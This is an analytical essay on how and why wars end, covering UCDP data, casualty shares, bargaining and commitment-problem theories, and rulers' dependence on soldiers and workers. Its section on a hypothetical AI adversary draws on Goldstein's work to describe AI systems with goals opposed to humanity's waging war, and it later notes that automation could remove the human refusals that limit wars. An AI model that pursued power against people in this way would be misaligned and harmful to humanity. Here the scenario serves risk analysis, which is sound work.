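# Why wars end short of annihilation, and whether an AI adversary would stop

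## How wars end and how many people they kill

War termination is the end of organised fighting, whether because one side wins, the two sides settle their dispute or agree a ceasefire, or the fighting peters out. Most wars stop long before either side has destroyed the other. The losing side usually still has a population and territory, and often an army, when the fighting ends, and the winner usually could go on killing but doesn't. Political scientists have several explanations for this, nearly all drawn from wars between humans. It is much less clear whether these explanations would hold for an artificial intelligence fighting people, partly because it might not need soldiers, workers or public support.

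### What counts as a war

Any count of wars depends on how war is defined. Most of the figures below come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden whose records go back to 1946. UCDP recognises a state-based armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force in a dispute over territory or government and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It classes the conflict as a war once battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. An interstate conflict is between governments. A civil war, which UCDP files under "intrastate" conflict, is between a government and an organised group inside the country, and other governments sometimes send troops to help either side.

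The main alternative is the Correlates of War project, an older American dataset that much of the statistical literature relies on. *Armed Conflict 1946–2001* (Gleditsch, Wallensteen and colleagues, 2002) points out that the project's datasets use a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, so they leave out the many small clashes that UCDP keeps, which matters a good deal when studying how wars end.

Wars between states are rarer than wars within them, but they have become more common. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began. Thirteen of these were wars under the 1,000-death rule. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023, including Russia against Ukraine, Iran against Israel, and India against Pakistan.

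### The ways wars end

UCDP also keeps a dataset on how conflicts end. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) distinguishes a peace agreement, which resolves the dispute or a central part of it, from a ceasefire, which stops the use of force without resolving the dispute. Victory means that one side has comprehensively defeated or eliminated its opponent, who may capitulate or publicly concede. A conflict that peters out is coded as "low activity", meaning that deaths fall below 25 a year without a signed agreement or a clear winner. For example, Kreutz dates the end of the Algerian rebel group GIA's war to 2003, although the group carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005 and its remaining members had joined another armed group by 2010.

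Kreutz also has a category called "actor ceases to exist", for conflicts in which a party disappears or turns into a different party. His examples are of political change rather than annihilation. The princely state of Hyderabad ceased to exist in 1948 when India absorbed it, and its inhabitants became Indian citizens. The Soviet Union ceased to be a party to the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh when it broke up. The scheme has no category for the killing of a whole population, which is some evidence that modern wars have seldom ended that way. In the textbook *Understanding Conflict Resolution* (2002), the Swedish peace researcher Wallensteen writes of defeat more generally that capitulation, dissolution and disappearance as an actor do happen, "but by no means all" conflicts end this way.

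### How often each ending occurs

*How wars end* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2022), a brief for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, reports how 63 conflicts between states ended between 1946 and 2005. Of these, 21 per cent ended in victory, 30 per cent in a ceasefire and 16 per cent in a peace agreement. The remaining 33 per cent had neither a clear winner nor an agreement. The figures come from the dataset introduced in *How and when armed conflicts end* (Kreutz, 2010). The brief calls all 63 cases wars, but the UCDP threshold for inclusion is 25 deaths, so some of them were small.

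A later tally of UCDP's interstate conflicts, which runs to 2023, lists 52 conflicts and 72 endings, of which 39 were "military" and 33 diplomatic. The 63 cases in the earlier count are probably separate episodes of fighting, so the number to compare them with is 72. A conflict that stops and flares up again has more than one ending, which would explain why the later tally has fewer conflicts than the earlier count has cases, despite covering a longer period. Ceasefires and peace agreements make up 46 per cent of endings in both counts, which supports this reading.

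The word "military" is more of a problem, because it covers both outright victory and petering out, which often has little to do with winning. Kreutz lists several reasons a conflict can fall below the threshold, including successful operations by the other side, but also a turn to non-violent methods, an attempt to explore negotiations, reorganisation, and fighting among the rebels. In the data to 2005, only about two in five endings without an agreement are victories. So a reader who took "39 military endings" to mean 39 conquests would greatly overestimate the number.

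When civil wars are included, petering out has become the most common way for wars to end. *The rise of endless wars*, from Vision of Humanity, the publishing arm of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that low activity accounted for about a fifth of all endings in the 1970s and almost seven in ten by the 2010s. Over the same decades, according to Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world*, decisive victories fell from 49 per cent of endings to under 9 per cent, and peace agreements fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent.

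Victory has been more common in older and larger wars. Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist, found that about 90 per cent of wars ended in military victory up to the end of the Second World War, and 50 to 60 per cent afterwards. Part of the gap between her post-war figure and the 21 per cent above probably comes from the difference in death thresholds, because a border clash that kills forty soldiers is much more likely to end without a victor than a war that kills forty thousand. Even when one side has won, it has rarely gone on to kill the people it has beaten.

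The stronger side wins wars less often than it used to. Sweijs and Bertolini cite a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft of wars between strong and weak opponents since 1800. The stronger side won about 71 per cent of them overall, but its share fell from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45 per cent after 1950.

Some recorded endings are closer to pauses. Of the 72 endings of interstate conflicts up to 2023, 18 were followed by renewed fighting within ten years. The rate was about 15 per cent after a ceasefire or peace agreement and 33 per cent after a "military" ending, though it's hard to know how much of the second figure comes from conflicts that had only gone quiet. Sweijs and Bertolini report that 37 per cent of the peace agreements reached between 1975 and 2018 broke down, and three quarters of those failures came within two years.

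### How many people die

The deadliest conflict of 2025 was the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts at least 94,700 deaths in that war during the year, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. The two countries have roughly 180 million inhabitants between them, so the fighting killed about one person in 2,000. The other 64 state-based conflicts together killed fewer than 60,000 people, an average of about 900 each. These counts are probably too low, because the program includes only deaths that its coders can verify in some way.

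Battle deaths are only some of the deaths that war causes. UCDP includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment among them, but separately counts the deliberate killing of civilians by governments or organised groups as one-sided violence. It recorded around 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times the previous year's figure, largely because of the massacres that followed the capture of El Fasher in Sudan. Neither category includes deaths from hunger and disease. In many wars these have killed more people than weapons did, because armies eat or burn the harvest, spread infections, and drive people from their homes into places without clean water or food.

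The table compares a typical war with some of the worst. The first row is a hypothetical war between two countries with a combined population of 50 million. It has 10,000 battle deaths, roughly the median for interstate wars in the Correlates of War list. The other rows are rounded from common demographic estimates, several of which historians still dispute.

| Population | Share killed or lost | What the figure includes |
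|---|---|---|
| Both countries in a typical interstate war | about 0.02% | Battle deaths only |
| World, Second World War | about 3% | Battle, massacre, hunger and disease |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | about 14% | The same |
| Poland, Second World War | about 17% | The same; about half the dead were Jews |
| German lands, Thirty Years' War (1618–48) | 15–35% | Net fall in population, mostly from disease and hunger |

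The first row differs from the rest by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the causes of death differ. Only about a third of the Soviet dead were soldiers, and many of them died as prisoners in German camps. In the German lands, fighting caused a small part of the deaths, while plague, typhus and famine followed the armies for thirty years. The German row also includes some people who fled and never returned, so it slightly overstates deaths. An explanation of why wars stop short of annihilation has to cover more than why battles stop, because a population can shrink by a quarter with rather few battles, and a regime can murder people well behind the front.

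Even so, in every row of the table most of the population survived. In some other cases that is not true, or barely true. Germany and its helpers murdered roughly nine in ten of Poland's Jews. Paraguay lost more than half of its population between 1864 and 1870 on some estimates, though demographers still dispute the total. In the 1750s the Qing empire destroyed the Dzungars of Central Asia as a people. Wars therefore usually end short of annihilation, but not always. Any explanation of the usual outcome has to allow for these exceptions, which may well be more informative about what happens when the usual limits are missing.

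The statistics also call for caution because the best data on how wars end begin in 1946, the year after the worst war in the table ended. They cover a period with nuclear weapons, United Nations peacekeeping and two superpowers that often pressed their client states to stop fighting. They are good evidence about how wars ended under those conditions, but weaker evidence about war in general, and weaker still about an AI adversary, since none has ever existed.

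### The AI adversary

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the University of Hong Kong philosopher Goldstein, offers the most useful description of such an opponent. It applies the standard theory of why states fight to a possible conflict between people and AI systems. It defines war broadly, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal, so neither side has to be a state.

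He confines the analysis to AI systems that meet three conditions. They have goals that conflict with humanity's. They can reason strategically, meaning they can predict what other agents will do and plan accordingly. And they have roughly human-level power, with a range of abilities broadly like that of humans, enough to carry out, for example, cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological attacks.

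Goldstein gives two reasons to accept the first condition. Developers train AI systems by indirect methods that can leave a system with goals they never intended. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more power and resources, so even a system with harmless-looking aims could compete with people for both. The AI safety literature calls this second argument instrumental convergence. It shows at most that interests would clash, not that anyone would fight, and Goldstein starts from the observation that most conflicts never become wars.

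Goldstein's third condition excludes much weaker systems, because they would pose little danger, and systems dramatically stronger than people, because he thinks strategic models of war don't apply to them. A person who treads on an anthill is not in a strategic contest with the ants, since what the stronger party stands to lose by fighting shrinks towards nothing as the gap in power grows. Excluding such systems is a sensible way to keep a model usable, but it leaves out the case in which the usual reasons to stop look weakest. "AI adversary" therefore has a slightly wider meaning in what follows. It means a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, with goals opposed to people's, the ability to plan strategically, and power comparable to a state's or greater.

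Goldstein says an AI adversary could be a single very capable system acting alone, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, company or government made up of different AIs. A war with them might resemble a war between states if the AIs had formed something like a government, or a civil war if they were working inside human countries. No AI system has fought either kind of war against people, so any conclusion about how one would end has to be based on why human wars end and which of those reasons depend on the enemy being human.

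There are three explanations for why wars end short of annihilation. The first is that fighting destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that each would prefer to more fighting. The second is that leaders cannot fight without soldiers, workers and a public, who can refuse to continue. The third is that supply problems and distance weaken an attacker as it advances, until it can go no further.

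## The view that war is bargaining and both sides gain by stopping

Political scientists' most detailed explanation for why wars stop short of annihilation is based on what each side loses by fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces formal work on war back at least that far. On this view, a state at war damages the other side, and threatens more damage, to get better terms than it could get by talking.

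The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner found much the same idea in Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. According to *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021), Wagner read Clausewitz as distinguishing absolute war, a fight to the finish, from real war, in which the prospect of such a fight presses both sides to settle. If that is right, we should expect wars to end early, and it is harder to explain why anyone fights at all.

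Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this puzzle in the form that most later work uses. Fighting harms both sides, whoever wins, so both would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting, and leaders know this beforehand. An explanation of a war therefore has to identify what kept the two sides from a deal that each preferred, as well as why a government expected to gain from fighting. Fearon thinks there are two good answers. The first is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. The second is a commitment problem, where a deal that both would prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

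### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 unit. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of winning all of it, and the war destroys 20 per cent of its value. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Together they expect 0.8, but they could share the full 1 unit if they did not fight. Any division that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 is better for both than war. These divisions make up the bargaining range.

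In Powell's general version, p is A's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, and the bargaining range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d whatever the balance of power. If p were 0.9 and d were 0.2, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92, so A could insist on a larger share but would still have no reason to fight for it. If A held less than 0.72, it could credibly threaten war. Powell shows that when both sides know all the facts, B then does best to give way, however much it has to concede, because A gets only what it could have expected from fighting and B keeps the share that war would have destroyed.

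Fearon gets the same result by subtracting a cost of war from each side's chance of winning. He measures that cost relative to what the side stands to gain. A government that cares a great deal about a province therefore has a low cost in his sense, even if it expects heavy casualties, and low costs narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

The same arithmetic applies once a war is under way. Stopping won't recover what the two sides have already lost, but more fighting would destroy more, so there should still be some division that both prefer to going on. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter 2003) treats the start, conduct, ending and consequences of a war as parts of a single bargaining process. In Powell's simplest model, the alternative to a deal is a war that eliminates one side or the other. Both sides are thus bargaining to avoid the annihilation of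 a state, which on this theory should happen only when something blocks the bargaining.

### When both sides expect to win

Optimism can block a settlement. If, in the same war, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, then A expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 units from fighting and B expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Together they want at least 1.12 units, but there is only 1, so no division satisfies both. Mild optimism would still leave room for a deal, because war destroys a fifth of the prize. The two estimates have to add up to more than 1.25 before the bargaining range disappears.

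The reason sensible leaders would disagree this much is less obvious, since at least one of them must be wrong and both would gain by sharing what they know before anyone is killed. Fearon argues that each has reasons to bluff or keep quiet. A state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and it would probably ruin its war plan by revealing it to prove that it would work.

His example of the second problem is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved over the previous decade. It could not convey this to the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and a convincing account of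 how it meant to win would have given away the surprise.

The bluffing problem appears in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, so Berlin could learn very little from the warning.

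The two sides may also agree about the military odds and still fight, because A does not know how much B minds the cost of a war. A larger demand gets A more if B gives in, but makes B more likely to fight. Fearon proves that under fairly general conditions, when A's own costs are low enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

### How fighting changes the estimates

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start when two countries disagree about their relative strength and stop when combat has corrected their estimates, through what he called the "stinging ice of reality". We can see how this would work by breaking A's estimate of 0.8 into its parts.

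Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B's army is weak, in which case A would win the war 90% of the time, and a 25% chance that it is strong, in which case A would win half the time. A's overall chance of winning is then 80%. Suppose also that a weak B would win the first battle 20% of the time and a strong B 60% of the time, and that B wins. Before the battle, the chance that B was weak and would win was 75% × 20% = 15%, and the chance that B was strong and would win was 25% × 60% = 15%. A should now think B is equally likely to be weak or strong, which lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning the war to 70%. If A loses a second battle with the same odds, it should put the chance that B is strong at 75% and its own chance of winning the war at 60%.

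| | A's estimate of its own chance | A expects from war | B expects from war | Total | Is there room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.12 | No |
| After one defeat | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.04 | No |
| After two defeats | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | Yes |

B's estimate of its chance of winning stays at 0.6 throughout, and the example leaves out the troops and ground that A lost in the battles. The two sides still disagree at the end, since their estimates add up to 1.2, but no longer by enough to make fighting worthwhile.

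If A proposes terms that a weak B would accept and B refuses them, A learns something about B's strength, as it could from losing a battle. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war in which the two sides fight and negotiate at the same time. In the model, offers and refusals reveal more than battles do, even though a government can bluff in negotiations and can't easily fake a battle. Both kinds of evidence lead the sides to settle before either has won. Neither has to believe that it is beaten, because the war is no longer useful once they have nothing more to learn from it.

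Slantchev (2006) later corrected one proposition in the article, about a case where fighting lasts just long enough to reveal what one side knows. He had miscalculated the other side's beliefs. I think the general account of learning is more secure than any precise prediction of how long learning takes.

### Deals that one side would later break

In other wars the two sides agree about the odds, but the odds are about to change. Suppose the disputed territory yields 1 unit in each of five periods. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war fought now, but only 0.1 from the second period onwards, perhaps because B's economy is growing much faster. The winner of a war keeps the territory permanently, but the war destroys a fifth of its yield in every period.

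If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.4 units, and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6. An even split in every period would give each of them 2.5, so both prefer that deal, among others, to war. But by the second period B could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period from fighting, and it will insist on at least that much, whatever it promised earlier. A can therefore count on at most 0.28 in each of the last four periods. Even if B hands over the whole yield of the first period, A gets at most 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12 from peace, so it fights for the expected 2.4.

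Both sides may understand all of this and wish it were otherwise. As Fearon points out, A can fear the peace it will have to accept once B has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. The size and speed of the change matter a great deal. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.2, A could rely on B to leave it 0.36 in each later period. That would bring A's total to 2.44, and it would just about prefer peace. In Powell's version, with no final period and very patient states, war follows when one side's chance of winning will fall by more than d/(1 − d). With a fifth of the prize at risk, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points.

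Powell shows that two other situations have the same structure. One is a large advantage from striking first, since a state that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 put a high value on attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of military power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. In the models, such disputes lead to war only when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance of power a lot at once. If each concession shifts it only slightly, the stronger side can keep taking a little more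 and the other will keep conceding, without a war.

Fears of decline are common in the history of great-power wars. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Germany's leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise to use that power with restraint in the Balkans. Fearon does not think this was enough to cause the war, since Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war. An AI adversary whose abilities grew every month would pose the same problem more acutely.

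### Why these wars tend towards total victory

Learning does nothing to solve a commitment problem, and it may make matters worse. Powell's main case is Britain before and during the Second World War. Throughout the 1930s British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became surer that they could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell also argues that Germany's air offensive in the summer of 1940 is hard to explain as a misjudgement of British resolve, because Hitler attacked in response to Britain's standing firm.

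This suggests why such wars are hard to stop halfway. If the problem is that the enemy will break any agreement once it can, the surest remedy is to disarm it or replace its government. Dan Reiter argues this in *How Wars End* (2009), and Britain in 1940 is one of his cases. By late May France was collapsing, and the learning account predicts that Britain would lower its demands. Halifax wanted to find out what terms were available. Churchill argued that any terms would leave Britain disarmed and at Germany's mercy, and the cabinet decided to fight on.

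Reiter treats Abraham Lincoln's conduct in the American Civil War similarly. In August 1864 Lincoln expected to lose the coming election, partly because the war was going badly, but he still demanded reunion and an end to slavery. In his first inaugural address, before the fighting began, he had argued that a negotiated separation would leave the two countries as neighbours with the same quarrels. He doubted that they would keep treaties any better than they had kept laws as one country.

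Powell adds that a state may also want to be rid of an opponent because deterring it costs money every year, which a victor could spend on something else. In his model, if the states are patient, at least one of them will prefer war whenever their combined arms spending takes a larger share of their resources than the war would destroy. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States did not attack, which suggests that a motive that leads to war in a model may be too weak to do so in practice.

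Total victory in this sense is much less than annihilation. In a review of Reiter's book, Slantchev reports that by Reiter's count about a quarter of all wars between 1815 and 1992 were "absolute". These include wars in which one state annexed another, but also wars in which the winner imposed a new government or a pacifist constitution. A commitment problem gives the winner a reason to destroy the enemy's power to fight. It gives the winner a reason to destroy the population only if the winner thinks it can't destroy that power otherwise.

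If only total victory solves a commitment problem, the theory has to explain why the other three quarters of wars ended without it. Reiter suggests that a government may settle for less when it loses hope of winning, when continuing would become far more expensive, when it has captured territory that makes it safe, or when a third party guarantees the peace. Slantchev finds these reasons reasonable but incomplete. Leaders could have foreseen the rising costs or called in a guarantor before the war, so it is still unclear why they had to fight first.

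In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) propose that the destruction of war itself brings peace. Their model treats war as a series of battles between two sides with limited resources. Each battle uses up some of those resources and may cause one side to collapse. A side attacked while holding back bears all of that risk, so both sides are strongly tempted to strike first.

Threatening a long and ruinous war does not deter a surprise attack, because neither side believes the threat. Both would want to settle such a war as soon as they could. As the fighting goes on, there is less left for an attacker to win, and at some point a threat to resist becomes believable. The two sides can then make peace, though by that stage each may be worse off than if it had handed over the whole prize at the beginning. This mechanism limits a war only if the fighting uses up things that both sides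 care about.

### Leaders who cannot afford to settle

A settlement that is good for a country can be disastrous for its government. The discussion so far has left this out by treating a state as a single decision-maker that bears all the costs of its wars. Powell models this conflict of interest by splitting state A into a faction in power, which takes most of what the state has, and a faction out of power, which gets just enough to keep it from rebelling.

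Suppose, for illustration, that A's rulers take 90 per cent of what the country gets while they are in power and 10 per cent if they lose power. They have a 20 per cent chance of staying in power if they settle, and a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win. In the original war, with even odds and a fifth of the prize lost to fighting, B would concede at most 0.6. That settlement is worth only about 0.16 to A's rulers, while war is worth about 0.33 to them, even though A as a whole expects just 0.4 from it. They will therefore fight, whatever B offers the country.

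Hein Goemans had already made a historical argument of this kind in *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of the First World War that looks at what happens to leaders after a defeat. A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses office but suffers nothing worse, and a dictator with a strong enough police force can survive a modest defeat. The dangerous regimes are those in between, which shut much of the population out of power but can't fully repress it. Their leaders risk exile, prison or death whether they lose badly or only slightly, so they have little more to lose from a gamble that will probably turn a small defeat into a large one but might bring victory.

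Goemans puts imperial Germany in this group. Its rulers feared that a peace without gains would bring down the political order at home, so they did not reduce their war aims as their prospects worsened. They gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war, and on a major offensive in the west in March 1918. When both failed, the Kaiser abdicated and fled to the Netherlands. The López government in Paraguay also refused to yield, and its people suffered far more.

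This is a real departure from the basic theory, since the country as a whole no longer gains from what its leaders do. But the logic of bargaining still holds, because these leaders were weighing what they themselves stood to gain and lose.

### How well the theory fits actual wars

The most basic prediction of this view is that most wars end in some kind of bargain. Leventoğlu and Slantchev report that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 (64 per cent) ended short of total military victory, with the two sides settling while both could still fight. Fortna finds that most wars before 1945 ended in victory. Both findings can be true, probably because a war can have a clear winner and still end with the loser giving up while it has an army left. Those cases are some of the most informative about why wars end short of annihilation, because the loser got something by stopping and the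 winner accepted it.

The evidence from how long wars last is more mixed. Powell cites data on 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. They lasted about fifteen months on average, but thirteen lasted at least three years and six at least five. Civil wars last much longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Learning can plausibly explain a six-month war, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a ten-year one, because by then each side has had ample opportunity to find out what the other can do. Alex Weisiger, in *Logics of War* (2013), argues that commitment problems cause the longest and deadliest wars, which would fit this pattern.

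None of these counts tests the theory directly, because they record how wars ended and how long they took, while the theory is about what leaders believed and feared. Testing that requires studying particular cases, and the results there are not very reassuring.

For the last fifteen months of the Korean War, the fighting was at a stalemate and only the treatment of prisoners held up a ceasefire. The two sides eventually agreed on roughly what had been proposed more than a year earlier. Reiter attributes the delay to a commitment problem, because returning all the prisoners would have strengthened the Communist armies. Elizabeth Stanley, in *Paths to Peace* (2009), attributes it to domestic politics. She argues that Stalin benefited from the war and kept the Chinese in it, and that peace became possible when he died and Eisenhower replaced Truman.

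Slantchev, reviewing both books, knows of no evidence for Reiter's account and finds gaps in Stanley's. He suggests another explanation, that Eisenhower's readiness to extend the war to China changed minds on the other side, but claims only that it seems more straightforward. His broader complaint, which I think is fair, is that the theories are so general that a historian can fit almost any war to them. The bargaining model is good at showing which explanations make sense, but so far it has been much less useful for identifying which one is true of a given war.

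### Long silences and stubborn beliefs

Fearon and Jin note that wars often include long periods in which each side fights for aims the other could never accept and hardly changes them in response to events, followed by a sudden turn to serious talks. If war is bargaining, one would expect much more bargaining during the fighting.

One attempt to explain long wars uses a model of a government that makes offers to a rebel group while fighting it. If the rebels' only secret is how much they mind the losses from fighting, the war shrinks to almost nothing as the government becomes able to make offers faster, so private information of that kind can't explain a long war.

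Things are different when the government doesn't know how strong the rebels are. Fearon and Jin compare this to buying a used car, where the seller's willingness to accept a price suggests that the car isn't worth it. A car buyer is usually stuck with a bad purchase, but a government that learns from the rebels' acceptance that they are weak can go back to war. The rebels know this, so they have little to gain from a generous offer and accepting it is dangerous. The two sides may therefore fight for a long time without serious offers, until the government has learned from the rebels' survival how strong they are. With reasonable numbers, such wars can last for years. This is a good reply to the objection, although it shows only that rational belligerents could behave this way.

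A simpler explanation is that leaders misjudge the situation. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* describes the possibility that each side is too optimistic and thinks only its own offers are serious, until fighting corrects their expectations. Stanley notes that governments may learn slowly because they get poor information or look at the wrong indicators.

In his original article, Fearon conceded much of this view. If leaders inferred military strength from their opponent's behaviour, diplomatic records should contain examples of someone reasoning that the enemy's firmness means defeat is more likely. He knew of no clear example from any international crisis, though leaders revise their views of an opponent's determination all the time. Honest error may therefore well be a more important source of disagreement about strength than secrets are. Wars would still end in roughly the same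 way, since people can learn from battles whether they were mistaken or merely uninformed, but stubborn people may need more battles.

### Stakes that cannot be divided, and very unequal sides

The model assumes that the sides can split what they are fighting over, but some things seem impossible to split. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon replies that governments can usually offer each other money or concessions on another issue, and that when they don't, the cause is more often domestic politics than the nature of the thing in dispute.

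Powell adds that even if the prize were truly indivisible, A and B could toss a coin for it. In the first example, each would then expect 0.5 units, compared with 0.4 from war. They don't do this because the loser of the toss would have no reason to accept the result. Indivisibility is therefore another commitment problem, and a court that both sides had to obey would solve it.

The theory seems to have trouble explaining wars between very unequal sides, because the weaker side should give in but sometimes fights, as Finland did against the Soviet Union and the Chechens did against Russia. Fearon suggests that a small state or group may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, which could get it better treatment afterwards. The Finns also faced the commitment problem already described. Both explanations are sensible, and in both the weaker side relies on its ability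 to make conquest difficult.

That ability matters more as the gap in strength grows. Suppose A is certain to win a war that would leave B with nothing, but conquering B would cause A losses worth 20% of what is at stake. A should then accept any deal that gives it more than 80%, which leaves B up to 20%. If A's losses would be worth only 1%, B could hope to keep at most 1%. B's share comes entirely from A's wish to avoid those losses. A bargaining range exists as long as they are above zero, but a range this narrow gives B very little protection, and either side could miss it by slightly misjudging A's losses.

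## The view that wars stop when people refuse to go on

The bargaining theory explains why leaders would want to stop a war. But some leaders expect to do better by carrying on, as Germany's did in 1918, and then something else has to stop them. In late October the German naval command planned a last battle against the British fleet, and sailors on several ships refused to put to sea. The revolt spread to the ports and then to the cities, and within two weeks the Kaiser had abdicated.

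Cases like this suggest that wars may end short of annihilation because people refuse to go on. The argument goes like this:

1. A war takes the work of a very large number of people, most of whom did not choose it.
2. These people can withdraw their work, and leaders cannot force all of them to continue, because the people doing the forcing could also refuse.
3. They will usually refuse before the war has destroyed either population, because they bear most of its losses.
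4. So wars will usually end short of annihilation.

Political theorists have long written about how leaders depend on their followers. Their theory gives much less support to the claim that followers will refuse in time, which is a claim about how people behave in wars.

### Why rulers depend on the people they rule

La Boétie was a French law student when he wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, in about 1552. The essay asks why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. He answered that people obey out of habit and upbringing, and because many of them profit from the arrangement. He thought they could bring the tyrant down without attacking him if they stopped serving him. He did not think guards made much difference, since the Roman emperors' guards had killed more emperors than they had saved.

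Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), argued that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers can rely only on opinion. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government is useful to them, that it has a right to rule, and that they have a right to their property. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion". Hume thought fear could add to a ruler's authority but could not create it, because one man's strength does not reach far, and anyone who fears a tyrant is afraid of the people who would obey him.

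The political philosopher Hannah Arendt built on the same idea in *On Violence* (1969). She distinguished power, which is people's ability to act together, from violence, which relies on weapons and other tools. Power always requires numbers, which violence can do without up to a point. She used the distinction to explain how revolutions succeed. Governments have always been so much better armed than their subjects that improvements in weapons hardly affect the odds. The outcome depends on whether the army and police are willing to use the weapons. Once they are not, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in places during the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

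None of this shows that people will refuse in time. Hume himself wrote that people are "prodigal both of blood and treasure" when they think justice is at stake, and a public that believes in a war may well push its government to continue it. If it is the losing army that refuses, the fighting ends, but whether the losers survive then depends on what the winner's soldiers and officials are willing to do. Arendt thought that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

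### The people a war needs

The effect of refusal depends a good deal on who refuses.

| Who refuses | What they provide | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | The fighting itself | Operations stop within days if enough of them refuse |
| Officers | Command and planning | Orders go no further, or the officers remove the government |
| Arms workers | Weapons, ammunition and repairs | Units run short once they have used up their stocks |
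| Taxpayers | Money | Slow, because a government can borrow or print money |
| Officials | Conscription, transport, rationing and tax collection | Supplies and recruits arrive late or not at all |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how several of these groups restrain governments in peacetime. Democratic states rely on most people paying their taxes voluntarily, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. They could also overthrow the government or stand by while somebody else did, so it has to be careful how it treats the part of the population they come from.

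Officers need the least organising to refuse, because there are few of them. During the unrest in France in May 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other French commanders there. Arendt points out that he went to ask for their support and got it by making concessions. If orders had been enough, he would not have had to leave Paris.

### If machines do the work

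Arendt saw one way for this dependence to end, which was for robots to replace human soldiers. This would eliminate the human factor, she wrote, and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an article version of the argument, cites a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was badly wrong about the date, but her reasoning does not depend on it.

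Roger Berkowitz applied her remark to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He accepts that people still have to build, program and maintain drones, but argues that a programmer or an electrician can justify continuing to work much more easily than a soldier ordered to kill dissenters. If he is right, automation will weaken the check on governments long before it eliminates the need for people.

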